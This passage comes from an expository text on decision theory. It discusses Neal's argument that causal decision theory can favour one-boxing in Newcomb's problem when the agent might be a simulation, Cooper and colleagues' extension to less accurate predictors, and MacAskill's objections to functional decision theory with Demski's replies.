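Neal's argument also needs the simulation to care about the real participant's winnings. The predictor will presumably switch the simulation off soon after it chooses, so the simulation won't spend any of the money itself. If you wouldn't care about the real participant if you were the simulation, you should choose as if you were real, and CDT again recommends taking both boxes. Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre, because the simulation has almost exactly the same thoughts as the real participant and is never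 sure that it isn't her. He doubts that complete indifference is even coherent, because who "I" am changes from minute to minute, and a person who cared only about her present self would have no reason to provide for her future.

This fits awkwardly with Neal's treatment of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where he stipulates that neither player cares at all about the other, however alike they are. He can answer that each player at least knows which one she is. But when you consider the case where you are the simulation, you suppose that the real participant is someone else, so the argument works only if you value another person's winnings. At even odds of being the simulation, CDT still recommends one box if you value each dollar the real participant gets at just over a tenth of a cent.

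It is uncertain whether anyone could build such a predictor. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of a person's physical state, and nobody knows whether a coarser copy would think the same thoughts. Neal guesses that a conscious simulation is possible in principle but would sometimes choose differently from its original. He notes that a predictor could exactly copy an artificial intelligence running on an ordinary digital computer, which would remove the difficulty, but he sets that case aside as a different problem.

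A predictor unsure of its simulation might run it three times and go with the majority. Neal calculates that if you and the simulations can all randomize independently, you should take one box with a probability of about 0.99983, which raises your expected winnings by eight cents over always taking one box. This small gain matters to him because it shows that the best plan may have you and your simulated copies choosing differently, which is a reason not to treat all of you as one person who must make one choice.

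Cooper and colleagues ask how far the argument extends to less accurate predictors. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin. On heads it fills the box or leaves it empty at random, and on tails it simulates you and acts on the result, so it is right 75% of the time. There are two views on how likely you are to be the simulation. On the first, finding yourself at the boxes gives you no evidence about the coin, so the probability of tails is one half and the probability that you are the simulation is one quarter. The second counts all the occasions on which someone like you faces the choice, which makes the probability one third. The same disagreement arises in the Sleeping Beauty problem, about a woman who wakes once or twice and can't tell the occasions apart. In this example CDT favors one-boxing on either view, by $249,250 on the first and about $332,667 on the second.

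The argument is weaker when the predictor hasn't simulated anybody. Cooper and colleagues suggest that you should perhaps still think you might be the prediction, if whether something counts as you depends only on how it behaves or functions. They show that such beliefs can make CDT agree with the best advance policy in a wide range of problems, though not in some where the prediction changes abruptly with the agent's policy. But it is hard to believe that Fiona might be a set of notes that the predictor wrote about her and used to predict her choice.

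Yet Yudkowsky and Soares explicitly allow for a predictor who works from notes. Neal wonders whether FDT gives better advice than CDT in any middle case, where the predictor's model is too accurate to count as prediction by category but not detailed enough to be conscious. There may be such a case. A chess coach can often foresee a pupil's move by working through the position as she would, noticing only the threats she will notice. The coach does this without creating a second conscious pupil or relying on statistics about people her age. If Newcomb's predictor works like the coach, Fiona has her reason for taking one box, while a CDT agent who is sure that she is the real participant should still take both.

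### Whether two systems run the same procedure

The coach's reasoning resembles the pupil's only up to a point, and FDT needs a standard for when the resemblance is close enough. MacAskill doubts that any fact could settle this. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the minus sign means the same thing in that country as it does here, the foreign calculator computes a sum and then reverses its sign, so the two run different algorithms. If the sign means the opposite there, they run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. The physical facts are the same in both cases. MacAskill concludes that whether a predictor ran Fiona's algorithm, and therefore what FDT advises, also depends on how someone chooses to interpret the predictor.

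The calculators by themselves don't seem to show this. On both readings, what the foreign calculator displays depends on what 6288 + 1048 comes to, and anyone who knows how it works can infer one display from the other. Subjunctive dependence may require only that. MacAskill's further point is harder to answer. On most accounts, a physical process carries out a computation if some mapping exists from its physical states to the steps of the computation, and with enough ingenuity one can find such mappings nearly everywhere. Part of the US economy might happen to match Fiona's procedure. She would then have to imagine a different economy whenever she imagined a different output, even though the economy is plainly irrelevant to her choice.

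One could require that the match be usable for prediction. A mapping contrived after the fact would fail that test as soon as Fiona faced a new problem. But this makes the test partly one of correlation, and FDT still needs a way to distinguish a process that follows her reasoning from one that is merely correlated with it.

MacAskill's other objection is that a trivial physical change can reverse FDT's verdict. In his example, a condition like the lesion makes people inclined to one-box and also leads, by a blind mechanism, to a million in the closed box. FDT treats this as a mere regularity and recommends taking both boxes. But if the mechanism includes an agent who looks at the condition, sees that it will make Fiona a one-boxer, and fills her box for that reason, FDT's defenders will presumably say that she should take one box. MacAskill finds it arbitrary that another agent's involvement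 should matter so much. There could also be a long series of intermediate cases, in which the agent understands less and less of what it is doing. FDT has to switch answers somewhere in the series, and he thinks it very implausible that a tiny physical difference could change what it is rational to do.

Demski replies that every theory that compares expected values has switching points. If one act is worth 0.999 and another is worth 1, a small change can reverse their order. CDT's advice can also flip when an agent is unsure which of two causal structures she is in and her probabilities shift slightly. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that an imperfect model weakens the dependence without removing it supports this reply. If a different output from Fiona's procedure would change the forecast with probability *d*, one-boxing is better for her when *d* is above 0.001, and near that point the two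 choices are worth almost the same. This answers the discontinuity objection as long as there is a fact about how large *d* is, so that objection depends on the one about algorithms.

In a comment below *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski argues that the problems behind this indeterminacy affect other decision theories too, and that FDT is only an attempt to address them directly. EDT, for instance, has serious problems when the agent is a computer program that can prove too much about what it will do. If the agent has already proved that it will take one box, it can't ask in the usual way what it would learn from taking two. Demski also thinks that questions unrelated to Newcomb's problem, such as whether an organism is suffering, require facts about which computations are running.

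That last point applies to Neal. His argument that CDT recommends one box against a nearly perfect predictor assumes that the simulation thinks your thoughts, so it also depends on there being a fact about when two physical systems are doing the same thing. A causal decision theorist who takes both boxes against every predictor doesn't need such a fact. Demski agrees with MacAskill that working out what would follow from a different output is a grave problem, and doesn't claim that FDT is excused because other theories share it, but doubts that any of them can avoid it in the end.
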